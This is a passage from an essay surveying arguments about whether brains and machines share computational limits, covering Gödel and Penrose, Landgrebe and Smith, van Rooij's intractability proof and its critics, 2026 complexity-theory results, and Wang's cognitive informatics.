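Gödel had drawn a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" mathematical problems, which no human proof could ever settle. He allowed that both could be true.

Suppose that some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that an idealised human mind can prove, and that all of them are true. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement that the machine cannot produce, so the mind cannot prove it. The mind cannot disprove the statement either, because the mind proves only truths. The statement is therefore absolutely unsolvable.

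Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines and that reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not claim to have proved either. He noted that if the mind were a machine, its inability to understand its own workings would make it wrongly seem boundless. People and machines would then share a limit, as Wiedermann argues for different reasons.

Even the either-or conclusion depends on what it means for a mind to be a machine. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos's warning that this is not obvious even for one person. A real mind has no ready-made list of the theorems it would prove given unlimited time, so the conclusion is exact only for an idealised mind.

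### Penrose's two arguments

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that mathematicians do not find truths by an algorithm they could know to be sound (to yield only truths). Critics largely accept this, but the algorithm could be sound without anyone being able to tell. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) points out that a supporter of AI should expect this.

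Penrose thought people could check the system by checking its parts, since they would be unlikely to rely on axioms or rules they found dubious. Chalmers replied that a computer simulation of a whole brain would not consist of neat axioms and rules. One could translate it into that form, but the resulting rules might be as hard to judge as the simulation.

Penrose (1996) conceded that an algorithm whose soundness people could never recognise is logically possible, but found it very far-fetched. It would have to handle mathematics beyond the reach of standard set theory, which can't have mattered to our ancestors' survival. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But selection could also have favoured a general capacity that is computational, so the evolutionary argument doesn't show which kind we have.

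Critics objected that mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose answered that mistakes can be corrected and that his argument concerns what people can grasp in principle. He added that if human mathematics were fundamentally unsound, most of science would be undermined too.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. Penrose restated it in 1996, roughly as follows:

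1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof available to people. Call this assumption "I am F".
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. The larger system F′, which is F with the assumption "I am F" added, is then sound too.
3. It follows that the Gödel statement of F′ is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out, from "I am F", that this statement is true, and F′ should contain all such reasoning.
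5. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture every human method of proof.

Chalmers considered this a much better argument than its predecessors, but he traced the contradiction to the assumption that we know our own reasoning to be sound, which leads to a contradiction by itself. Suppose S is the statement "this reasoner does not believe S". The reasoner can work out that believing S would lead it to a contradiction, so if it is consistent, S is true. If it is also certain of its own consistency, it will conclude that S is true and so believe S, which makes S false. This happens whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so the contradiction is not evidence that human minds exceed computers.

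Penrose responded by limiting what the reasoner may assert. If it makes only claims of the form "this computation never stops", it can trust all its own assertions without running into the paradox, because S does not have that form.

Most logicians who have since examined the newer argument have not been persuaded. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, found that its premises are inconsistent if truth and knowability apply to statements without restriction, and that the usual restrictions either break the reasoning or need further presuppositions. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* proves that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. A more sympathetic analysis, *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, takes two steps that Koellner had rejected and defends them for statements of arithmetic only, but still finds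 the argument partly inconclusive.

Feferman agreed with Penrose's conclusion and thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, yet he wrote that the argument from Gödel did nothing to strengthen that opinion.

If Lucas or Penrose were right, no one could build a computer with all the cognitive abilities of a person, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains. But a machine that failed only on its own Gödel statement could still be far better than people at medicine, engineering and almost all of mathematics. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 therefore don't count against Lucas.

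The argument also does not rule out other kinds of artificial mind. Lucas accepted that a sufficiently complicated artefact might become unpredictable and start to have a mind of its own, though he would no longer have called it a machine. Penrose's argument is about computation, so it would not apply to a device that used the same physics as the brain.

Watching what people do can't settle the question, because some program could reproduce any finite record of human proofs. Physics or neuroscience would provide better evidence if it found a brain process that no Turing machine could simulate. Penrose suggests looking at quantum-gravity effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, but nobody has found such a process.

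### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company in Cologne, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, reach a similar conclusion without using Gödel. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) they argue as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
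3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is superintelligence.

They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which follow fixed rules and behave predictably. All computers are logic systems on this view, and so is a nuclear reactor until it gets out of control. A complex system has at least one of seven properties:

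- It evolves, so the kinds of states it can be in change over time.
- Its parts interact in ways that depend on which parts they are.
- Several physical forces act in it at once and cannot be separated.
- Energy from outside keeps it from settling down.
- Its behaviour depends on its context.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.
- It is non-ergodic, which means that averages lose essential information about it.

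Coin tosses are ergodic because tossing one coin a thousand times gives much the same results as tossing a thousand coins once. Human lives are non-ergodic, since observing a thousand people for one day is a poor guide to how one of them will live over a thousand days. Landgrebe and Smith think the brain has all seven properties, including non-ergodicity.

They regard large language models as logic systems that compute a likely continuation of a text from regularities in their training data. In their view, the models understand nothing and cannot respond intelligently to a truly new situation. They also argue that no training data could be adequate for conversation, because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy.

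The point about conversation would also imply that people cannot learn to talk, since they too hear only a tiny fraction of what anyone might say. Language models have now solved mathematical problems whose solutions were not in their training data, which contradicts the view that they cannot handle anything new.

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, has made the fullest reply. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving one. They cite the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility, but their evidence is that no known mathematics can model complex systems and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg expected no breakthrough. This shows only that the task is very hard at present. Rapaport (2022), in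 *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. The lack of a proof does not show that all cognition is computable, and Rapaport claims only that there is no known logical reason why AI must fail.

Rapaport also rejects the premise that human-level AI must emulate the brain. He distinguishes simulating a function, which is getting the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating a system, which is getting them in the same way. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies without modeling a human brain. Human-level AI needs abilities somewhere within the human range, and there is no generic brain to copy. It doesn't need perfect models of the world either, because people manage with very incomplete ones.

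Landgrebe and Smith deny ever demanding perfection. They say that mathematics captures only regularities, so nobody can model even a parrot's response to a new problem at any level of exactness. Their argument still assumes that engineers must be able to model an ability before they can build it. The developers of a language model have no theory that predicts in detail what it will be able to do. They adjust billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and the model gains abilities they did not design.

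Chaos is also a weaker obstacle than it seems. It prevents anyone from forecasting the weather on a given day next year, but a computer can still generate a realistic year of weather. Likewise, being unable to predict what a particular person will say next would not prevent a machine from talking as sensibly as people do.

If the argument from complex systems worked, it would matter far more in practice than Lucas's, because it would rule out machines that cope with everyday life as well as people do, not just machines that can establish the truth of their own Gödel statements. It is also much easier to test. Landgrebe and Smith describe human-level AI partly as the ability to handle problems in the human environment about as adequately as people can, and their examples include looking after young children in a playground and answering a heckler with a witty remark. A machine that did such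 things reliably in unfamiliar settings would refute their argument, however it worked. Repeated failure, despite much more computing power and better training, would support their argument without proving that success is impossible.

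## The argument that intractability limits brains and machines alike

Landgrebe and Smith think the brain cannot be modelled mathematically. Iris van Rooij, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, starts from the opposite premise, that cognition is computation, and reaches an equally discouraging conclusion about human-like AI. Van Rooij argues that any mind, whatever it is made of, has limited time and memory for its computations, and that some problems require far more.

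### Theories of the mind that no brain could carry out

Psychologists often describe a mental ability as a function, a rule that pairs each possible input with an output. For example, a theory of vision might pair every pattern of light on the retina with the arrangement of objects most likely to have caused it. Such a theory describes what the mind works out but not how.

The tractable cognition thesis is that limits on computing resources constrain human cognitive abilities, because brains are finite. Van Rooij (2008) explains in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* that psychologists can use it to test theories of what the mind computes. Such a theory is acceptable only if a brain could do the proposed computation in a realistic time.

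A theory of cognition can fail because it requires too much computation. Suppose someone is choosing which of n possessions to pack for a trip, and the only way to find the best combination is to try all 2ⁿ. A computer that tries 10¹⁸ combinations a second needs about a second if n is 60 and about 40,000 years if n is 100. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more possessions in the same time, because each one doubles the work and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. People can choose from 100 possessions in far less time, so a theory in which they compare all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations is wrong, however fast neurons are.

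Many well-known theories have trouble with this test. In slides for a cognitive science conference, van Rooij (2018) lists theories of planning, vision, language learning, belief and decision-making that researchers had reported to be intractable. One is the theory that people update a whole web of connected beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, a computation that is NP-hard in general.

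Many psychologists define a tractable problem as one that can be solved in polynomial time. Van Rooij argues that this definition could rule out true theories, and proposes a looser one, fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and k measures one feature of the input. f may grow exponentially, but it depends only on k, so the problem stays manageable for large n as long as k is small.

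An example is a couple choosing wedding guests from 100 people, some pairs of whom are feuding. They want to invite as many people as they can without inviting both members of any feuding pair. This problem is NP-hard in general, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. But if the couple will leave out at most ten people, they can take any feuding pair, at least one of whom must go, and try removing each person in turn. For each option they do the same with another feuding pair still on the list, for at most ten rounds. This produces at most about 2,000 partial lists, and checking each against all 4,950 pairs takes about ten million steps, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Doubling the number of possible guests roughly quadruples the work, while doubling the number of people the couple may leave out multiplies it by about a thousand.

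On this view, people cope with hard problems because the feature that makes those problems take so much computation is usually small in everyday life. A theorist then has to identify that feature. For example, *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, by van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, examines a model of analogy-making that is intractable if it has to work for every possible input.

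The evidence from psychology mostly favours the looser definition. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review of work on how people learn categories, understand sentences and reason about one another, describes several cases that don't fit the polynomial definition but do fit van Rooij's. In one social reasoning task, however, the difficulty people experienced didn't match the computational demands, so complexity theory is at best a rough guide to what people find hard.

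Other psychologists explain people's success by pointing to evolution, which may have given us quick rules of thumb, specialised mental modules, or a knack for using limited effort well. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that each of these proposals only moves the intractable problem to evolution, which would have had to find the right rules or modules. The objection is fair if evolution is supposed to have found the best possible ones, but it has less force if natural selection merely kept whatever worked better than the available alternatives.

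If the extended Church-Turing thesis is true, the argument applies to machines as well as brains, so Besold and Robere extended the tractable cognition thesis to AI in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (2013).

### Learning human behaviour from examples

In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody can produce human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions and can draw examples of human behaviour at will.

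They call Dr Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person showed in it. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length K, that satisfies the following condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that are human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. If 5 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in some situation, a program that picks at random succeeds 0.5% of the time. A has to beat chance by a margin ε(n), which can be tiny but must not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, but its probability of doing so must also be no smaller than 1/nᵈ for some d.

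This requirement is very weak, yet by the theorem no method can meet it in polynomial time. If the theorem applies to people, even a crude imitation of human behaviour is intractable.

The proof is a reduction, meaning that it turns a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another that researchers believe to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. It concerns strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and it comes with a guarantee. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. The reduction runs roughly as follows:

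1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Run it on the labelled strings, as if each string were a situation and its label were a person's behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 50%.
3. If a perfect short program exists, the method will sometimes find a short program that beats 50% by a detectable margin. Otherwise it never will, because there is no such program to find.
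4. Test whatever the method produces on fresh strings. A hundred thousand are plenty to tell 51% from 50%. Repeat everything until a misleading result is very unlikely.
5. This gives a fast, randomised way to solve an NP-hard problem, and therefore every problem in NP.

Hardly anyone believes such a way exists, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method. They present the result as a proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Real engineers work in worse conditions than Dr Ingenia and have had only years to work. In a talk abstract on the website MathPsych, van Rooij infers that AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys", and that people who mistake them for minds get a distorted picture of their own thinking. Van Rooij and colleagues want AI to return to its older role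 as a source of concepts and formal models for the study of cognition.

### Whether human behaviour is a worst case

Guerzhoy (2024) makes the most detailed objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, which identifies a gap between the first two steps. Step 1 supposes a method that learns from human behaviour, but step 2 works only if the same method also learns from strings whose labels may follow any pattern, provided that a fast program could generate the examples. A method could be excellent at learning what people do and still be useless on such strings.

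The proof works if Dr Ingenia's method must handle every such pattern. In that case, though, the theorem is about learning arbitrary patterns, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are easy to produce but infeasible to learn.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even imply that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

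Van Rooij and colleagues attach some weight to the fact that their theorem covers only examples that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes very little. The output of a cryptographic function is also easy to generate, though it is designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour has far more structure than such output. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

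A defender could say that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, so some human behaviour is that hard to learn. But as Guerzhoy points out, people have small working memories and need pen and paper to follow a long algorithm. Learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps. Without them, the problem may stop being interesting, because nobody can predict the output of a person encrypting messages with a secret random key, and this has little to do with intelligence.

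Guerzhoy also thinks a correct proof would have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks learn easily from photographs because their structure suits natural images. A proof that rules out human-like AI would need to show that no feasible method has a bias that suits human behaviour.

This objection defeats the proof, though not necessarily its conclusion, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible. The dispute is over which assumptions are allowed. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, published a report on one of van Rooij's talks that includes the qualification that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

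Language models are good evidence that a large part of human behaviour is nothing like the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance. Within months, they learned from examples to predict the next word of ordinary human writing far better than chance, which is much more than the condition in AI-by-Learning requires. They aren't a strict counterexample, because writing is only part of what people do and the theorem concerns how the required computation grows as situations get larger.

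A repaired proof also wouldn't rule out superintelligence, because the theorem is about copying people. A machine that designs drugs or proves theorems doesn't have to do it the way a person would.

### Working backwards from behaviour to the mind

In 2021, Rich, van Rooij, Ronald de Haan and Todd Wareham proved a related result about cognitive science itself. They modelled a scientist who observes behaviour and tries to infer the mental process behind it, and showed that this inference is intractable in general, even in idealised conditions.

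Part of the trouble is that the number of candidate programs doubles with every extra bit of length, and many of them behave identically. A child who answers 56 to "seven times eight" may have added seven eights or memorised a table, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to reconstruct the human mind from a record of what people say and do. Scientists also have other evidence, since they can time the child's answers or scan the child's brain. And engineers don't need to copy the mind to match its abilities, as Rapaport pointed out, so the result limits attempts to understand minds much more than attempts to build them.

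### What intractability leaves open

Some cases of an NP-hard problem may be easy. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be true is easy if every clause contains only two variables, and programs called SAT solvers routinely handle large practical formulas. P ≠ NP could be true while such programs and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about", as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow puts it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). To show that intractability limits minds, one would have to show that the problems that matter to them are among the hard cases.

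People also usually settle for good answers instead of perfect ones. This makes some hard problems easy, but not all of them. The case that some stay hard became much stronger in October 2026, when OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which can take one of k values. Each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each value for one variable and following the links to find the others. But Khot conjectured that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can.

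Suppose the feuding wedding guests must sit in two rooms, and the couple want to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best arrangement would. Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, it also implies that even slightly beating the standard technique is NP-hard for a whole range of optimisation problems. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, both brains and machines face limits on approximate answers as well as exact ones.

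But these limits apply to guarantees, and a method without one can still do very well on the cases that come up in practice. Helsgaun's method, for example, found an almost perfect tour of Sweden.

Two systems under the same kind of limit can also differ enormously in what they can solve. Suppose one system tries all 2ⁿ combinations of n choices, while another has learned to discard bad options early, so that its work grows as 1.1ⁿ. The work grows exponentially for both, but at 10¹⁸ steps a second, the exhaustive system can handle about 60 choices in one second and the selective system about 435. The exhaustive system would have to run about 10¹¹³ times faster to match that. A better method can therefore help far more than faster hardware. This is a problem for forecasts of superintelligence that rely on hardware alone, but it gives no reason to think that human methods are close to the best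 available.

### Which hardness assumptions survived 2026

Nearly all of these results are conditional. AI-by-Learning and the wedding list are intractable only if some problems in NP lack fast methods. Complexity theorists have built a large body of work on unproved assumptions like this one, and AI systems settled several of those assumptions in the autumn of 2026.

| Assumption | Content | Status in early December 2026 |
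|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above 0 | Refuted in October |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | No method solves every formula of length L in 2 to the power L^0.99 steps, or with any other exponent below 1 | Open |
| 3SUM hypothesis | Checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps | Refuted in October |
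| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding the shortest route between every two of n places takes about n³ steps | Refuted in October |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Telling almost solvable unique games from almost unsolvable ones is NP-hard | Proved in October |
| VP ≠ VNP | An algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP | Proved in November |

The improvements to 3SUM and shortest paths are tiny. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995, starting from an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n². It falls to half of n² only when n reaches about 10³⁷⁶, even ignoring the overhead of a more complicated method. Both problems already had polynomial-time methods, so the refutations hardly bear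 on what a brain could compute.

They do bear on how far to trust assumptions like these. The evidence for both hypotheses was decades of failed attempts to find faster algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many researchers regarded the puzzle about triangles in networks, to which both problems reduce, as one of the most reliably hard in their field. Their new algorithm solves a version of it. The same reductions that had led researchers to presume related problems were hard then yielded faster algorithms for some of them, such as comparing RNA structures. Belief in P ≠ NP rests partly on the same kind of evidence, although the evidence there is stronger, because tens of thousands of equivalent problems have all resisted efficient solution.

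The Exponential Time Hypothesis mattered more to arguments about minds because it set a lower bound on the time needed to solve NP-hard problems. Under the hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. The new algorithms beat this bound. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that their running time is 2 to the power of roughly n log log n / √(log n), an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

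It does so extremely slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT until a formula has about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the technique used in today's SAT solvers.

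Most theorems built on the hypothesis also still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show how to rebuild them on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 and which the new algorithms don't contradict. For example, finding a round trip through a network that can be drawn flat was thought to take time at least 2 to the power of some multiple of √n. Under the older hypothesis, the exponent can be only slightly smaller than √n. Some researchers had never believed the stronger hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic, told AFP that the refutation felt like vindication (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

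The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are different because they establish hardness without any assumption. They concern the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers. To compute it, one takes every way of picking one entry from each row and column, multiplies the picks, and adds up the products. The determinant is the same sum with some of the products subtracted, and it has a fast method. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that any general method for the permanent that uses only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in n. The proved minimum is far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

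P versus NP remained open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow is sure that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show, among much else, that no setting of a neural network's weights solves a problem such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is more hopeful about a proof. He puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell. A day after giving the 96% figure, he wrote that he felt a proof was "not far" (Basu and Sabin 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

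A proof that P = NP would remove the basis for van Rooij's theorem, but it would change little in practice if the method behind it were too slow to use. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't quite complete the theorem. Because the reduction relies on random sampling, the theorem needs the slightly stronger result that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised methods either. Even that wouldn't answer Guerzhoy's objection, since it would still be unknown whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

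## How cognitive informatics compares natural and artificial intelligence

Van Rooij and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably work out the mind's inner processes from behaviour. Cognitive informatics depends on researchers finding out what those processes are, from behaviour or otherwise, and building machines that work the same way. Yingxu Wang, a professor at the University of Calgary, founded the field in 2002 with a keynote lecture at its first conference. According to *Cognitive Informatics*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, the field aims to understand how people acquire, represent and communicate knowledge and to design computing systems that approximate those processes.

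Wang presents cognitive informatics as the third generation of the study of information. The first was Shannon's theory of signals and channels, and the second treated information as any property of the world that people can abstract and represent. Wang (2011), in *Transdisciplinary Advancements in Cognitive Mechanisms and Human Information Processing*, objects that both overlooked the brain, where all information begins and ends. Wang proposes studying the natural intelligence of humans and other living things, then building "cognitive computers" that perceive, learn and reason with concepts. Wang has also invented several algebras for this purpose, arguing that numbers and sets alone cannot express concepts or knowledge.

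### From data to intelligence

*Cognitive Informatics* (Wang, Howard, Kacprzyk et al., 2018) sorts the things a brain handles into four levels. Data is raw quantities, information is data with a meaning, knowledge is information that someone has connected to what they already know, and intelligence is the set of abilities that turn information into behaviour. For instance, a thermometer reading of 39 °C is data, "the child has a fever" is information, the link between fever and infection is knowledge, and calling a doctor as a result shows intelligence.

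Each level has its own unit. Data are measured in physical units such as degrees, and information in bits. The unit of knowledge is the "bir", short for binary relation, which links two concepts. The unit of intelligence is the "bip", a binary process in which an event triggers a behaviour.

Wang, Widrow and colleagues (2023), in *The odyssey to next-generation computers*, illustrate the levels with a 10,000-input AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1.

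| Level | Unit | Size of the AND gate at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Data | physical unit | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ bits, one output for every possible input pattern |
| Information | bit | 10,000 bits, one for each input |
| Knowledge | bir | 2 rules: output 1 if every input is 1, and 0 otherwise |
| Intelligence | bip | 1 function, AND(n), which works for any number of inputs |

The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has 3,011 digits, so no machine could store the full table. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is intractable for a machine that learns from data, but that a human brain quickly reduces it to a simple function. They call this the fundamental difference between today's machine learning and natural intelligence.

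The gap between the table and the rules is real, but the comparison favors the person, who already knows that the circuit is an AND gate. Someone who didn't know this and tried random input patterns would see only zeros, because only one pattern in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ produces a 1. They would naturally conclude that the gate was broken.

A machine can have the same kind of head start. If a program assumes that the gate is an AND of some of its inputs, it can find out which ones by trying only the 10,000 patterns in which exactly one input is 0. An output of 0 shows that the input set to 0 matters. If all 10,000 outputs are 0, every input matters and the program has found the two rules. So the learner's starting assumptions make the problem easy or hard, whether the learner is a brain or a computer. These assumptions are the inductive bias that Guerzhoy found missing from the argument about learning human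 behaviour.

The new units also lack what makes the bit useful. Wang and colleagues offer a theorem that the bir is the basic unit of knowledge, on the ground that any complex relationship reduces to links between pairs of concepts. But some relationships can't be reduced this way without adding other concepts. Suppose Ann gave Bob a pen and Cleo a book, and Dan gave Bob a book. Written as pairs, these facts link Ann with Bob, Ann with a book, and Bob with a book. Those links don't rule out that Ann gave Bob a book, although she didn't.

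One can represent an act of giving by adding a concept for the act and linking the giver, the receiver and the gift to it. But the number of birs then depends on how one chooses to write the facts down. Shannon's measure depends only on the probabilities of the messages, so he could use it to prove limits that hold for every possible code. No comparable limit follows from counting birs or bips.

Another theorem in the 2023 review ranks "cognitive information" above Shannon's kind and the kind computer scientists use, but it merely restates definitions. Wang defines cognitive information as a pair of numbers, the size of a message in bits and 2 raised to that size, and the proof is that the first number already covers the older measures. The review also gives the second number in bits, which is odd because it counts the possible messages of that size (1,024 for a 10-bit message).

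### Models of the brain and its memory

Wang's Layered Reference Model of the Brain arranges mental processes in layers. The lower four layers are sensation, action, memory and perception, which Wang regards as subconscious and compares to a computer's operating system. Above them are the conscious layers of cognition, inference and intelligence. A complicated activity is a temporary combination of basic processes, much as a program combines simpler routines.

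The first version of the model, in 2006, had 37 processes in six layers. Wang listed 43 in seven layers in 2011, and the 2018 and 2023 papers list 52 in seven. Wang and colleagues write that the model "reveals" these processes, but the total depends on how finely one divides mental activity. Recognising a friend's face, for example, could count as one process or five. The list may still be useful to software designers as an overview, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a brain can do.

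The design for a cognitive computer also matches components to parts of the brain, but the evidence for these matches looks thin. Its inference engine corresponds to the thalamus, which neuroscientists know mainly as a relay between the senses and the cortex. Newton Howard of Oxford, a contributor to the 2018 paper, sounded sceptical there of any single scheme, though he was writing about medical treatment. He thought the brain too complex for a "one size fits all" operating model because receptors differ from person to person.

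The object-attribute-relation model describes knowledge in the brain as a set of objects, a set of attributes and a set of relations between them. An apple would be an object, red and round would be attributes, and learning that apples can be green would add a relation. Wang proposes that neurons stand for objects and attributes, while synapses, the junctions between neurons, stand for relations. On this view, learning consists of making new connections, so memory does not fill up like a container.

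Wang's model is plausible because it builds on the standard neuroscientific idea that learning changes synapses, but its formal version is less precise than it looks. Wang and colleagues write the relations as the set of all pairs of an object and an attribute, which taken literally would link the apple to "liquid" as firmly as to "round". They presumably mean only some of those pairs.

### A single scale for people and machines

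The hierarchical intelligence model places people and machines on the same five-level scale. Wang and colleagues label the levels reflexive, imperative, adaptive, autonomous and cognitive. A knee-jerk would be reflexive, and a payroll program, which follows its instructions, would be imperative. An adaptive system adjusts to circumstances in ways its designers fixed beforehand. An autonomous system can act without such preparation, and a cognitive one acquires knowledge and reasons with it.

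Wang and colleagues argue that computers have been stuck at the adaptive level for more than 60 years because nobody can program every future behaviour in advance or train a machine on every situation it might meet. Landgrebe and Smith start from much the same premise and conclude that human-level AI is impossible, whereas Wang concludes that it needs a new type of computer that doesn't rely on programming or training in advance.

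The scale ranks systems mostly by how they acquired their abilities. It puts pretrained, data-driven systems at the reflexive level, so a language model belongs there however well it reasons. The scale is therefore a poor way to test whether machines have reached or passed human ability.

Wang's group has demonstrated the alternative on a small scale. Their system built a network of relations among more than 600 common English concepts in under a minute, and they report that it analyzed meaning more accurately than the linguists who write dictionaries. Those concepts are a tiny share of an adult's vocabulary, and relating word meanings accurately is still far short of the thinking and creativity that the review promises from cognitive computers.

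### What the compatibility theorem establishes

Wang's most direct statement about limits is a theorem relating natural and artificial intelligence. It rests on "abstract intelligence", which Wang defines as the general mathematical form of intelligence, the ability to turn information into behaviour and knowledge. *Cognitive Informatics Foundations of Nature and Machine Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), a keynote lecture, had already described a generic model of this kind. In the 2011 book, the theorem states that natural intelligence, artificial intelligence and two other machine forms "are compatible by sharing the same mechanisms of" abstract intelligence. They differ only in how they are implemented and how capable they are.

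Wang then derives the corollary that "all real-world paradigms of intelligence are a subset of" abstract intelligence. In a comment on it, Wang goes further and writes that natural intelligence dominates artificial intelligence, so one should not expect "a computer or a software system to solve a problem where ...". Wang adds that nobody can design an AI system for a problem with "no solution being known collectively by human beings as a whole".

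The theorem and the corollary are true by definition. Wang introduces abstract intelligence as the general form that the other kinds embody, so the others share its mechanisms and fall within it. The comment makes a substantial claim about the world, that AI falls short of people, but this doesn't follow from the corollary. Cats and dogs are both subsets of mammals, but that doesn't mean dogs can do only what cats can do. To reach the claim, Wang needs the further premise that engineers must already know the solution to a problem before they can build a machine that solves it.

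That premise is false, because a programmer often needs to know only what a solution would look like and how to search for one. Nobody knew a near-perfect travelling salesman tour of Sweden until Helsgaun's program found one, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove.

Wang's comment concerns solutions that humanity already knows, and these don't include a solution that would take a clerk a billion years to reach. The claim would be true if it meant only that computers solve nothing that people cannot solve in principle, in Wiedermann's sense.

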